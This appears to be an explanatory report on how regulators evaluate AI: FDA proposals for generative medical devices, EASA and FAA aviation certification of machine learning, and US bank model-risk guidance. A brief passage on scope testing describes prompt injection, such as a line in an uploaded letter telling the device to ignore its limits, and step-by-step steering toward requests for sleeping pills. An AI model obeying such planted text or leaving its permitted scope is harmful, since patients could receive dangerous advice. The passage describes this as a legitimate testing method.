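The test of escalation measures how soon a device detects danger and how often it raises a false alarm. A patient might first complain of heartburn, then mention sweating, and only in the fourth message describe pain spreading to the jaw. Testers would measure how long the device takes to recommend emergency care and whether it keeps wrongly reassuring the patient. They would also count unnecessary referrals as harm. If 10 in 1,000 users have an emergency, a device that sends everyone to hospital will catch all 10 but also send 990 people who did not need to go. The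 Chamber supports assessing both kinds of error.

To assess scope adherence, testers would try to make the device act outside its intended use. They might use prompt injection, which hides instructions in material the software reads, such as a line in an uploaded letter telling it to ignore its limits. They might also plead with it, or move a conversation about diabetes step by step towards a request for sleeping pills. A device that stayed within scope by refusing legitimate questions would also fail. Of the ten elements, this one comes closest to requiring evidence that a system stays within its permitted scope, though passing would not prove that it does so in every setting.

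Calibration means that a device's confidence matches how often it is right. The FDA would treat false confidence about contested or outdated information as a safety failure. For example, a model might confidently recommend a blood pressure target that a newer guideline has replaced. A related skill is deferral, which means recognising when a question needs a clinician and passing it on.

The agentic element applies to software such as a program that looks up a patient's kidney results, chooses a dose and sends a prescription to the pharmacy. Testers would check that the agent treats an empty field from the laboratory system as an error, not as a normal result, and that it stops for human approval before an irreversible step. The FDA proposes no separate framework for agents but has asked whether they need extra evaluation and oversight. It acknowledges that some agents may not be medical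 devices.

Hospitals can learn little from today's clearances about how two products compare. If every maker tested its device on the same benchmark, reviewers could compare the scores. But the FDA recognises three weaknesses of public benchmarks. Test questions can end up in a model's training data, so that a high score partly reflects memorisation. Models can all score so well that the test no longer separates them. And the questions may not represent the patients who will use the device. Reusing a benchmark makes the first two problems worse, so a shared one would need a steady supply of unseen questions.

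The FDA would expect makers to set their methods and pass marks in advance and to use graders independent of both the device maker and the model developer, even if the grader were a language model. Innolitics welcomes language-model graders because expert time is expensive. In its example, people annotate 1,000 reports instead of 10,000, and a language model trained on their work judges the rest. Innolitics has a commercial interest in the idea because it sells such grading systems, but the saving could be large. However, the grader may miss the same errors that the device makes, and a larger sample would not reveal them, so clinicians would have to keep checking part of the grader's work.

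Industry dislikes the word "competency". The Chamber argues that it implies human-like or general ability, and wants tests of defined tasks such as collecting a patient's history or recognising when to escalate. In practice the two sides are fairly close, since the FDA also ties its tests to intended use. The objection still matters for how people interpret a passing result. An examiner can assume that a doctor who interprets a difficult heart tracing correctly can also read the date on it. Language models have less predictable gaps in ability, so a good result on one task is weaker evidence of ability on another.

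Lenz, who advises device companies at a law firm, suspects the new terms may confuse makers, because benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation. Her more serious criticism is that the FDA's paper does not discuss how to write design requirements for a product whose outputs vary. Makers normally derive their pass marks from those requirements.

The tests may also leave out some users. In *The FDA Is Asking the Public How to Regulate AI Medical Devices*, a newsletter article published during the comment period, neuroscientist and autism advocate Ruttenberg (2026) objects that the paper never mentions neurodivergent users. The subgroup element would be the natural place to include them. An autistic patient, for example, might describe severe pain in flat, literal terms, and a device that relies on signs of distress could underestimate the urgency.

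### Five forms of clinical confirmation

Benchmarks cannot fully show how a device will work with real patients and staff. The FDA therefore describes five ways to confirm the results, in rising order of rigour and patient exposure. A maker of the chest-pain software could use them as follows:

1. In a retrospective evaluation, it runs the software on messages that real patients sent in the past. It may add synthetic cases where real ones are scarce.
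2. In a shadow deployment, the software processes live cases, but its outputs do not reach anyone involved in the patient's care.
3. In standardised patient interactions, trained actors describe symptoms to the software and answer its questions.
4. In clinician adjudication, doctors judge how the software handled real cases, with or without knowing which answers came from it.
5. In a prospective study, patients use the software under a plan fixed in advance, and the maker follows what happens to them. Some of these studies would be randomised trials.

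The earlier methods are cheaper and safer, but they leave out parts of real use. Old messages contain no replies to questions that only the new software would ask. A shadow deployment uses current patients but cannot show whether they would follow the advice. Actors can hold a full conversation, but they know they are not ill. The FDA says it might not require a prospective study in every case, which would continue its present practice. The Chamber asks for examples of when a shadow deployment would provide evidence reliable enough to support a review.

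When no single answer is correct, the FDA suggests comparing the device either with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". These standards are quite different. About half of clinicians are at least as good as the median one, so a device that only matched the median could be worse than the doctor a patient would otherwise see, though it could be a large improvement for a patient who would otherwise see nobody. A widely used device may also repeat one mistake across thousands of patients, whereas different doctors tend to make different mistakes.

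The FDA acknowledges that some of these designs may be too small to measure effectiveness in the traditional way, and it asked commenters how to set sample sizes. Lenz finds the five methods reasonable and notes that they are already used for other kinds of devices. She expects sample size and statistical analysis to be the difficult part.

### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring afterwards

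The FDA is considering whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if its maker monitors it more closely after sale. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) and Innolitics quote the proposal. Makers could repeat the benchmarks periodically and compare the scores with the original thresholds. Independent clinicians could review a sample of real conversations, and software could check for drift.

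Innolitics, a consultancy that has lobbied for this trade since 2024, calls it the most important idea in the paper. It argues that a premarket study measures one version of a device on one group of patients, months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything. Monitoring continues after launch and can find rare failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics' clients would benefit from cheaper approval, but its argument about rare failures is sound.

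The trade's value to patients depends on how common a fault is and how much of the device's use people review. Suppose a device holds 10,000 conversations a day and gives a dangerous answer in 1 of every 1,000. Clinicians who review 100 random conversations a day will find a dangerous answer about once every ten days, by which time about 100 patients will have received one. A premarket test of 3,000 realistic conversations would have had a 95% chance of revealing the fault before it put any patient at risk.

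An equally strong premarket test for a fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would need about 300,000 conversations, more than most makers could afford to have clinicians grade. Once on the market, the device would have that many conversations in a month, but clinicians reading 100 a day would take nearly three years, on average, to find one example of the fault. Monitoring therefore helps with rare faults only if something examines most of the conversations. The FDA has asked whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could review some of them, and the safety case would then have to include the agents' error rates.

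Someone also has to be responsible for the monitoring. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that healthcare provider groups want the FDA to hold developers accountable for safety and performance, because developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. This is reasonable for faults in the model, which an individual doctor has little chance of detecting. However, hospitals often have information that developers lack, such as whether a patient who stayed at home later had a heart attack, and developers could do little monitoring unless hospitals shared those outcomes. A lawyer interviewed by MedTech Dive expects monitoring to rely heavily on developers, which would suit the providers but leave developers largely checking their own products.

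The law may be a larger obstacle. Lenz writes that the monitoring proposals may require new legal authority, whereas the premarket ideas seem to fit existing processes. Under current quality rules, a design change after release triggers new verification, but a generative device may get worse without a design change. If the FDA accepted weaker evidence before sale and then could not enforce the monitoring, patients would take on the extra risk and get nothing in return. Lenz adds that the FDA's guidance on other devices already allows data collected after sale to settle some remaining questions about effectiveness, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to use this option.

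### Master files for foundation models

Many makers will build their devices on another company's foundation model without knowing much about how that company trained it. The FDA therefore suggests a voluntary Foundation Model Device Master File. The model's developer would send information directly to the FDA, which would keep it confidential. With the developer's permission, a device maker could then refer to the file in its own submission without seeing the contents.

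According to Innolitics, the FDA would like the file to cover the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare, benchmark results for different groups of patients, and its safeguards. The FDA would also like to know whether audit logs are available and whether the developer commits to giving notice of updates. Notice matters because a supplier can change the model inside a device without the device maker deciding to change it.

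Filing would not authorise the model for any medical use. Each device maker would still have to show independently that its product is safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). The file would mainly save work. Wilson Sonsini's *FDA Introduces a Potential Review Architecture for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that companies could reuse the same confidential information across several submissions.

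The FDA recognises that model developers have "limited incentive to disclose" this information, and asks what would make the files useful. A developer that earns most of its money elsewhere gains little from helping a few device makers through review. It may fear that details of its architecture or training data will leak, or that a written list of known failures will be used against it in a lawsuit. A promise to announce updates could also slow its releases. Innolitics thinks some developers might take part anyway to attract healthcare customers, and device makers could encourage this by choosing suppliers that file.

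Confidentiality makes disclosure more likely, but it would leave hospitals dependent, as they are now, on what the device maker chose to publish.

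## What must an AI system show to be certified for aviation?

To get an AI system certified for aviation, the applicant has to show that it will fail rarely enough, with stricter limits for failures that have worse consequences. For the worst failures, the limit is about once in a billion flight hours. Testing can't confirm a rate that low, so applicants mostly have to show that their engineers designed the system soundly. Aviation authorities have judged conventional software this way for decades, but they are still working out how to do so for software that learns from data. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published far more detail on this than the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

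### Severity classes

Engineers first list the ways each function of an aircraft could fail, then rank these failure conditions by their worst effect. For large aircraft, the rank sets the highest acceptable probability of the failure and usually also the level of care that the software requires.

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Software level | Failure-free hours needed to show this by testing |
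|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A | 3 billion (about 340,000 years) |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 1 in 10 million | B | 30 million (about 3,400 years) |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, a heavy workload, perhaps injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 300,000 (about 34 years) |
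| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | 1 in 1,000 | D | 3,000 (about four months) |

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from accident records. When regulators set it, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft system failures caused roughly a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one accident per 10 million hours for all systems together. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, which left each with a limit of one per billion flight hours. The rules also require that no single fault can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the fault is.

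The last column of the table applies the rule of three. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need more than 340 years to complete 3 billion hours. For its most dangerous functions, aviation therefore relies on evidence about the design. For a major failure condition, 300,000 hours is a lot of testing but not an unreasonable amount.

### Conventional software

Engineers can use the failure rates of a pump's or sensor's parts to estimate how often it will break. Software does not wear out, but if it contains an error, it will fail every time the conditions that trigger the error occur. EASA notes in its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 2, March 2024) that safety assessments therefore do not quantify software reliability, and instead assume that a recognised development method has made the risk of a serious error small enough.

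The recognised method for software on board aircraft is DO-178C, a standard that the US body RTCA published in 2011. It sets 71 objectives for level A software, 69 for level B, 62 for level C and 26 for level D. At the higher levels, people other than the developers must check more of the work.

Most of these objectives depend on tracing. Suppose the aircraft must warn its crew if it descends below 500 feet with the landing gear up. Engineers break this requirement into smaller ones, such as "compare the radio altitude with 500 feet ten times a second", until each is simple enough to turn directly into code. A reviewer can then trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check that code, and can trace any line of code back to the requirement that justifies it. Code that serves no requirement must be removed, since it might do something nobody intended. Developers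 must also show that their tests ran every line and, at level A, that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

This method does not prove that level A software fails less than once in a billion hours. Authorities accept it because people can understand and review the code, and because software developed this way has a good record in service.

### Why tracing fails for a neural network

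A neural network that finds runways in camera images consists of a short program and several million numbers. The program multiplies and adds, and a reviewer could trace it to its requirements in an afternoon. But the network's behavior depends on the numbers, which the training process set. Nobody can say which requirement a given number serves, or whether the network would be safer without it. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, the two standards bodies writing rules for machine learning in aviation, describes a low-level design that the machine develops and that engineers cannot trace directly to the functions the aircraft needs.

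Measuring code coverage also loses most of its value for a neural network. Processing a single image runs nearly every line of the program, so one test can reach almost full coverage without showing how the network handles fog.

Requirements are also a problem. Engineers can write "detect the runway from three miles away", but they need a neural network because they cannot break this down into rules about pixels. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning concludes that assuring the safety of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

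### EASA's AI levels

EASA bases its requirements on how much harm a failure could do and how much authority people give the system. It rates authority on a four-level scale. Issue 2 covers levels 1 and 2 in detail, and a paper EASA presented to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September includes level 0 (EASA, 2026).

| Level | What the AI does | Authority of the human user | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
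| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | No direct contact with the AI | Sorting sensor data |
| 1A | Improves the information a person sees | Full | Highlighting other aircraft in a camera image |
| 1B | Helps a person choose | Full | Suggesting a radio frequency |
| 2A | Acts under a person's direction | Full, with the power to override | Configuring the aircraft for an approach |
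| 2B | Shares decisions and tasks with a person | Partial, with the power to intervene in every action | A virtual co-pilot |
| 3A | Decides and acts by itself | Limited, when an alert calls for it | A drone fleet whose operator can end a flight |
| 3B | Decides and acts with nobody involved | None | A fully autonomous aircraft |

An applicant must classify a system by the most independent thing it can do, and choose the higher level if in doubt. A virtual co-pilot that spends most of a flight reading out checklists is still classified as level 2B if it can also take over the throttle.

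EASA also limits how much harm a failure could do. Under Issue 2, it will at first accept supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, only for software at level C or below. For unsupervised learning, which uses data without labels, the limit is level D. EASA says it set these limits because operators have little experience with such systems and because EASA does not yet know how applicants could meet some of its objectives for the most critical software.

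The cap keeps machine learning in the part of the severity table where testing can still supply much of the evidence. Combining two networks may not get around the cap, because networks that learned from similar images tend to make similar mistakes. If each network fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, well within the catastrophic limit. But if the second fails in a tenth of the cases in which the first does, both will fail once in a million hours, a thousand times more often than the limit allows. EASA wants applicants to check that supposedly independent parts have uncorrelated errors, and it does not let them use a backup to justify a lower software level for a learned component.

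### Learning assurance

EASA replaces tracing with learning assurance, which is evidence that the data and training process are sound enough for the system's safety role. Because nobody can check the reason for each number in a network, reviewers check what data the network was trained on and how well it performs on cases outside that data. For a camera system that shows pilots where the runway is, the work would go roughly as follows.

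1. **Define the operational domain.** The applicant describes who will use the system, for which tasks and in what conditions, such as daylight approaches to paved runways with at least three miles of visibility. It then writes a more detailed version for the network itself, with properties of the camera such as brightness, contrast and blur from vibration.
2. **Set requirements for the data.** These cover where the images come from, how people label them, how accurate the labels must be and how well the images represent the domain.
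3. **Collect the data and look for gaps.** One method divides the domain into boxes and counts the images in each. Five conditions with ten ranges each give 100,000 boxes, so even 100 images per box would take 10 million images. Synthetic images can fill some gaps.
4. **Keep the test data separate.** The images for the final tests must not include any that the developers used to train the network or compare versions.
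5. **Fix the training plan.** The applicant records the type of model, the training method and the performance it expects, and confirms that the network will not learn in service.
6. **Bound the error on new data.** The applicant estimates how much worse the network could perform in operation than it did during development.
7. **Test the network twice.** Engineers test it after training and again after converting it to run on the aircraft's computer, because the conversion can change its answers.
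8. **Update the safety assessment.** The measured error, with a margin for uncertainty, becomes an estimate of how often the system will fail. If the estimate is too high, the applicant has to improve the network, narrow the domain or add a safeguard elsewhere in the aircraft.

The sixth step is mathematically the hardest. EASA calls the difference between the error in development and the error in operation the generalisation gap, and asks for a numerical bound on it. One way to get a bound is to test the finished network on n independent images from the domain. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, the true error rate is, with 95% confidence, no higher than

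measured error rate + √(ln 20 / 2n)

With 10,000 images, the margin added to the measured error is about 1.2 percentage points, so a network with a measured error of 1% has a true error below about 2.2%. Reducing the margin to 0.1 points takes about 1.5 million images.

EASA points out that such errors are averages. If 1 image in 100 shows a snowy runway, a network that fails on all of those images and no others has an error rate of only 1%, but it is useless to a pilot landing on snow. The bound also doesn't cover images from outside the domain. EASA therefore wants the system to detect when it has left its domain and respond safely, for example by removing the guidance from the display and alerting the pilot. Detection is fairly easy when the inputs are a few numbers, such as speed and temperature, but much harder when they are images.

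*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA gives applicants only limited guidance on how to turn assumptions about the aircraft's operation into requirements for the network and keep the two connected. EASA acknowledges in Issue 2 that current machine learning may not be good enough to meet some of its objectives.

### Explainability and human oversight

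EASA separates the explanations pilots need from those engineers and accident investigators need. A pilot on final approach may need to know only that the camera system can no longer detect the runway and why, for instance because the sun is low. An investigator needs recorded inputs and outputs and as much insight into the network as its developers can provide.

At level 2, the user must be able to override the system at any time. EASA warned in its September 2026 paper that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, because people may trust a system too much or too little. It suggested that authorities ask whether the human role is realistic when things go wrong, and how the applicant has dealt with alerts, training and recovery. It also suggested asking what the system should not be used for, which test results alone cannot establish.

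The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, wants a stricter limit. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article on EASA's proposals, it argues that humans must remain the only decision-makers, which would rule out much of level 2. The association also considers "black box" systems unsuitable and wants AI to meet the same standards as any other aviation system. Taken literally, this would exclude neural networks, because they cannot meet the tracing requirements of DO-178C. If it means an equal level of safety, EASA agrees, and the dispute is about whether learning assurance can show it.

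### From guidance to rules

The concept paper is guidance, but it already affects certification projects. By May 2023, EASA was applying its earlier concept papers to such projects through special conditions, which are requirements an authority writes for a design its existing rules do not cover.

EASA began to turn the guidance into general rules on 10 November 2025 with a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07. The notice, partly a response to the EU's AI Act, contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and covers levels 1 and 2. Bailey reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* that the public had three months to comment. EASA told Halldale that the proposal initially limits how critical an AI system may be and does not permit learning during operation. Developers would instead retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a controlled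 process.

The specifications will have little force until EASA connects them to the rules for aircraft, air traffic control and other fields. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA's plan for this work, lists 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks to amend. EASA planned to begin amending them with a second notice in 2026, but did not include one in its September list of recent work.

On 3 June 2026, EASA published a proposed Issue 3 of its concept paper and invited comments until 12 August. According to EASA, the new issue adds level 3; reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error; and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the opening chapters, reports that EASA would allow off-the-shelf models such as large language models in some roles, with strict limits on how much harm a failure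 could do, and that it considers artificial general intelligence outside what anyone can certify at present.

For level 3, EASA proposes two kinds of oversight. In remote oversight, a person steps in when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, an independent technical system monitors the AI in place of a person. Delegated oversight is most convincing if the overseer is simple. For example, engineers could write conventional software that lands a drone if it leaves its permitted area, and trace every line of it. If the overseer were another neural network, an authority would have to ask whether both networks might miss the same danger.

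Issue 3 would also count a system's safety benefits in its favor. Certification has traditionally considered only what happens when a system fails, so a warning system that prevented many accidents but occasionally missed one got no credit for those it prevented. EASA suggests that a system with a demonstrable net safety benefit could qualify with evidence one level lower, except where a failure could be catastrophic. The reasoning is sensible, but the applicant would have to estimate the benefit before the system had much operating history. If the estimate were too optimistic, the system would be checked less strictly and would also benefit passengers less than expected.

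### Monitoring in service

Under EU rules, the company that holds the approval for an aircraft design must collect and investigate reports of problems and tell EASA about potentially unsafe conditions. If EASA finds a condition unsafe, it issues an airworthiness directive requiring operators to fix the problem by a deadline.

EASA wants companies to look for problems with AI before there is an incident to report. Issue 2 asks the applicant to decide in advance which data to record, what to measure, how often to evaluate it and which values should prompt action. The maker of the runway camera system might record how often pilots use the system outside its domain and how often the system disagrees with the aircraft's satellite position. It would then use these data to update its original estimate of the failure rate. US medical device makers have no general duty of this kind. EASA's monitoring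 objectives are also not yet binding in general, but an authority can impose them on a particular project.

### AI tools on the ground

Aviation companies also use AI to design, inspect and maintain aircraft. Under EASA's proposal, a tool used for this work may not need approval if people or other tools fully and independently verify its output. If a company relies on the output in safety-related work without such a check, the tool should go through qualification, which shows that it is reliable enough for that use.

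Suppose a maintenance firm uses AI to find cracks in X-ray images of turbine blades. If an inspector examines every image without seeing the AI's answer, the inspector may catch cracks the AI misses, so the tool might not need qualification. If the inspector looks only at the images the AI flags, nobody checks the blades it passed, and the tool would need qualification. DO-178C already treats conventional software tools in much the same way. Exempting the tool in the first case saves work, but the exemption depends on the inspector continuing to examine every image carefully, even after the AI has been right 5,000 times in a row.

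### The FAA and the joint standard

The FAA published a strategy for AI, the *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, in July 2024, but has nothing as detailed as EASA's objectives. The agency thinks the aviation industry lacks a method for assuring the safety of AI, according to Unmanned Airspace's *FAA's initial roadmap for AI safety assurance*. In the roadmap, the FAA calls locked models "learned" AI and adaptive models "learning" AI, and warns that adaptation may weaken a system's original safety case. Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes a passage in which the FAA holds the system designer and AI developer, "not the AI itself", responsible for meeting the requirements.

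*FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (Weitering, 2024) notes that the FAA gives no dates for the adoption of AI, whereas EASA expects pilot assistance and human-AI teaming this decade and fully autonomous airliners around 2050. In the Halldale article, however, the head of training at a flight school says that EASA expects no approvals at level 2 or 3A before 2035. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a June 2026 report on research that ended in 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

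Both authorities could eventually accept a common standard as a way to show compliance, as they do with DO-178C. SAE International, a US standards body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart in aviation electronics, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write one. The standard is called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The first ballot, which ended in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page later listed the document as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

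The first version will cover only locked models trained by supervised learning, and in aircraft only software up to level C. It leaves out information security and human factors, so a company could follow the whole standard without showing that pilots can use its system safely. The draft would also allow machine learning in somewhat more critical air traffic control software than EASA accepts under Issue 2. Unless the draft's limit or EASA's changes, a supplier could meet the standard and still not get EASA's approval.

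### What has been certified so far

Very little certified aircraft equipment seems to use machine learning, and probably none does in a role where a failure could be catastrophic. In September 2026, EASA said the industry was exploring AI to assist aircrew and air traffic controllers, but named no approved product. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected the first European approvals to be for systems that warn pilots if they risk running off the end of the runway, followed by systems that detect other aircraft. In both roles, the AI informs a pilot, who makes the decision.

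Automation without machine learning is much older. Garmin's Autoland, which the FAA first approved in 2020, can land a small aircraft if the pilot falls ill, but it follows rules that engineers wrote. Certification has kept learned software out of such roles much more effectively than it has kept out autonomy.

Other uses of AI are less directly involved in flying the aircraft. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* (2025) lists visual inspection in maintenance, assessing trainee pilots, managing air traffic flow and detecting debris on runways.

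### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX was certified in 2017, and two crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor caused flight control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. MCAS contained no AI, and it met its requirements. Tracing its code would not have revealed the mistake, which was in the requirements and the assumptions behind them.

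Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. In 2016 it extended the function to low speeds and let it move the stabiliser about four times as far, based on readings from a single sensor. Boeing had classified an unintended activation in normal flight as major, not catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. If Boeing had rated it catastrophic, the rule against single faults would have forbidden a design that depended on one sensor. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had not included the many alarms that a failed sensor would set off at the same time.

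The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing. US law allows the agency to authorise a manufacturer's own employees to make certification findings on its behalf. By November 2016, according to the US transport department's inspector general, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the aircraft to Boeing. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays well enough informed. The panel found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate.

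Boeing had withheld some information the FAA needed. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic, and that Boeing had not told the FAA. In a 2021 settlement with the Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about the extension of MCAS to low speeds. As a result, manuals for US airlines did not mention MCAS. The inspector general also found that, within the FAA, flight test staff knew about the extension but key certification engineers did not.

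Monitoring detected the danger after the first 737 MAX crash. The FAA estimated that without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. It warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

The FAA grounded the aircraft for 20 months. MCAS now compares two sensors, activates only once per event and cannot overpower a pilot who pulls back on the controls. EASA, which had relied heavily on the FAA's original work, made its own assessment before letting the aircraft return to service in January 2021. In December 2020, Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can act without a pilot's command. It also gives the FAA more control over the employees who certify on its behalf.

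EASA's cap on machine learning depends on the same kind of severity rating that Boeing got wrong. A company that wants to use a neural network has a strong reason to rate the network's failure as major, since a hazardous rating would rule it out. The rating often depends on what the pilot is supposed to do, especially at level 2, where a person must notice the AI's mistake and override it in time. For critical design features, the 2020 law requires the FAA to review the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates the finding that the feature complies.

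## What do bank supervisors ask of AI models?

US banks approve their own models, and supervisors then judge how well they have done it. No agency certifies a credit model, though examiners may later ask for the bank's records and question the people involved. By contrast, the FAA had to certify the 737 MAX, even though Boeing's employees checked much of the aircraft on its behalf.

Three federal agencies employ these examiners. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve supervises bank holding companies and some state-chartered banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises most other state-chartered banks. If examiners find a weakness, they can issue a supervisory criticism, which is a confidential instruction to correct it. For serious problems, an agency can issue a formal order or fine the bank.

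### SR 11-7 and its replacement

For fifteen years, banks managed model risk using SR 11-7, guidance that the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in April 2011. It defined a model as almost any quantitative method that uses theories and assumptions to turn data into estimates. The agencies asked banks to have models validated independently and to review each one at least once a year. The FDIC adopted the guidance in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the replacement of SR 11-7.

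SR 11-7 became a de facto standard for both banks and suppliers, who relied on it heavily, as the law firm Orrick notes in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). But it was poorly suited to newer software. RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance website, reports that banks could not get a clear answer on whether a language model counted as a "model", and that some validation teams reviewed continuously updated models on a fixed annual cycle. It also quotes Rob Nichols, president of the American Bankers Association, as saying the old guidance had created "a great deal of regulatory uncertainty".

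On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve numbers SR 26-2. They also withdrew a 2021 statement on models that detect money laundering, and the OCC withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell says the new guidance is more flexible than the old and defines a model more narrowly. The Federal Reserve expects it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also matter to smaller banks that use many models or unusually complex ones.

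### A credit-scoring model, step by step

Suppose a bank with $80 billion in assets wants to use machine learning to estimate how likely a personal loan applicant is to default within a year. It makes 200,000 of these loans a year, averaging $10,000 each.

The software counts as a model under SR 26-2, which covers complex quantitative methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into numerical estimates. It turns an applicant's income, debts and payment history into a probability. A rule that rejects every applicant under 18 is not a model, because the agencies exclude simple arithmetic and fixed rules that don't apply such theories.

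The bank next decides how material the model is, based on its exposure and purpose. The exposure is large because the model affects $2 billion of lending a year. If it led the bank to accept loans with a default rate one percentage point higher than expected, and the bank lost 60% of each defaulted loan, the error would cost $12 million a year. The purpose is also important because the model helps decide who gets credit. The bank should therefore check it thoroughly. The bank may do little more with a model it considers immaterial than keep it on a list and watch for changes that would make it material. This means the bank can save itself work by choosing a low rating, as an aircraft maker can when rating the severity of a failure.

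The agencies also want banks to consider models together. If the loan model and the model that sets credit card limits use the same credit bureau data, one error in those data could affect both.

The bank should have objective experts critically review the model throughout its life, a process known as effective challenge. These experts need to know enough about credit models to find a flaw, be independent enough to report it, and have enough standing to get it fixed. An analyst whose bonus depends on the number of loans is not independent, and a validator whom the head of lending can overrule has too little standing. The agencies judge a review by its rigour and do not require a separate validation department. This gives banks useful flexibility, but an examiner can confirm that a department exists much more easily than assess how rigorous a review was.

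To assess conceptual soundness, the reviewers ask whether the model's design and data suit its purpose. If the developers trained it on loans made from 2022 to 2025, when US unemployment was low, the data contain little information about how borrowers behave in a recession. The data also cover only people the bank chose to lend to, so the model may be unreliable for applicants unlike them. When a model's theory is hard to examine directly, reviewers can use interpretability measures, which estimate how much each input affects the result, or compare the model with another. Suppose the new model gives a defaulter a higher risk score than a non-defaulter in 80% of pairs, and a traditional scorecard does so in 79%. The reviewers might then ask whether an improvement of one percentage point justifies using a model that nobody fully understands.

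Outcomes analysis compares the model's predictions with what actually happened. The bank might test the model on 25,000 past loans that its developers had not used in training:

| Predicted default rate | Loans | Expected defaults | Actual defaults | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 100 | 104 | 4% |
| 3% | 10,000 | 300 | 318 | 6% |
| 6% | 5,000 | 300 | 390 | 30% |

The model ranks the three groups correctly, and chance could easily explain the small errors in the first two groups but not the error in the third. If the third group's true default rate were 6% and borrowers defaulted independently, the number of defaults would fall within about 34 of the expected 300 in 95% of such tests, since 2 × √(5,000 × 0.06 × 0.94) ≈ 34. The actual number is 90 above the expected 300. Borrowers do not default quite independently, because a recession hurts many of them at once, so the reviewers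 would allow a wider margin.

The agencies set no maximum error. If the bank's own limit is an excess of 10%, the model fails in the riskiest group, and the bank should consider adjusting or rebuilding it. The bank could also add an overlay (a manual correction to the model's output) that raises the group's predicted rate from 6% to 7.8%. If it lends only to applicants with a predicted rate below 7%, it would then reject the whole group.

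Once the model is in use, the bank has to wait up to a year to learn whether a new borrower defaults, so it also needs earlier warnings. Many banks use the population stability index (PSI), which measures how much the mix of applicants has changed. If e is a group's share of applicants in the test data and a is its share now, then, summing over all the groups,

PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a / e)

In the test data, the three groups made up 40%, 40% and 20% of the loans. If a rival bank stops lending to risky borrowers and the shares among this bank's applicants become 25%, 40% and 35%, the index is about 0.15. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 indicates little change and one above 0.25 a large change, so 0.15 would justify a closer look. The index measures the change in shares, not whether predictions are wrong, but here the growing group is the one for which the model underestimates defaults.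 SR 26-2 does not prescribe any such index, and it leaves the bank to decide how often to monitor the model and when a change to the model calls for new validation.

If a bank's marketing department later wants to use a model's scores to choose who receives credit card offers, the bank should analyse that use separately and review its controls. This is the closest SR 26-2 comes to a requirement to stay within scope, although it concerns how people use the model, not what the model might do by itself.

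The same principles apply if the bank buys the model from a supplier, who may keep the code, data and method secret. The bank should still learn what it can about the design and the development data, and check that the model remains accurate and suitable. It can run the outcomes test above without seeing the code, but it may not find out whether the training data included a recession.

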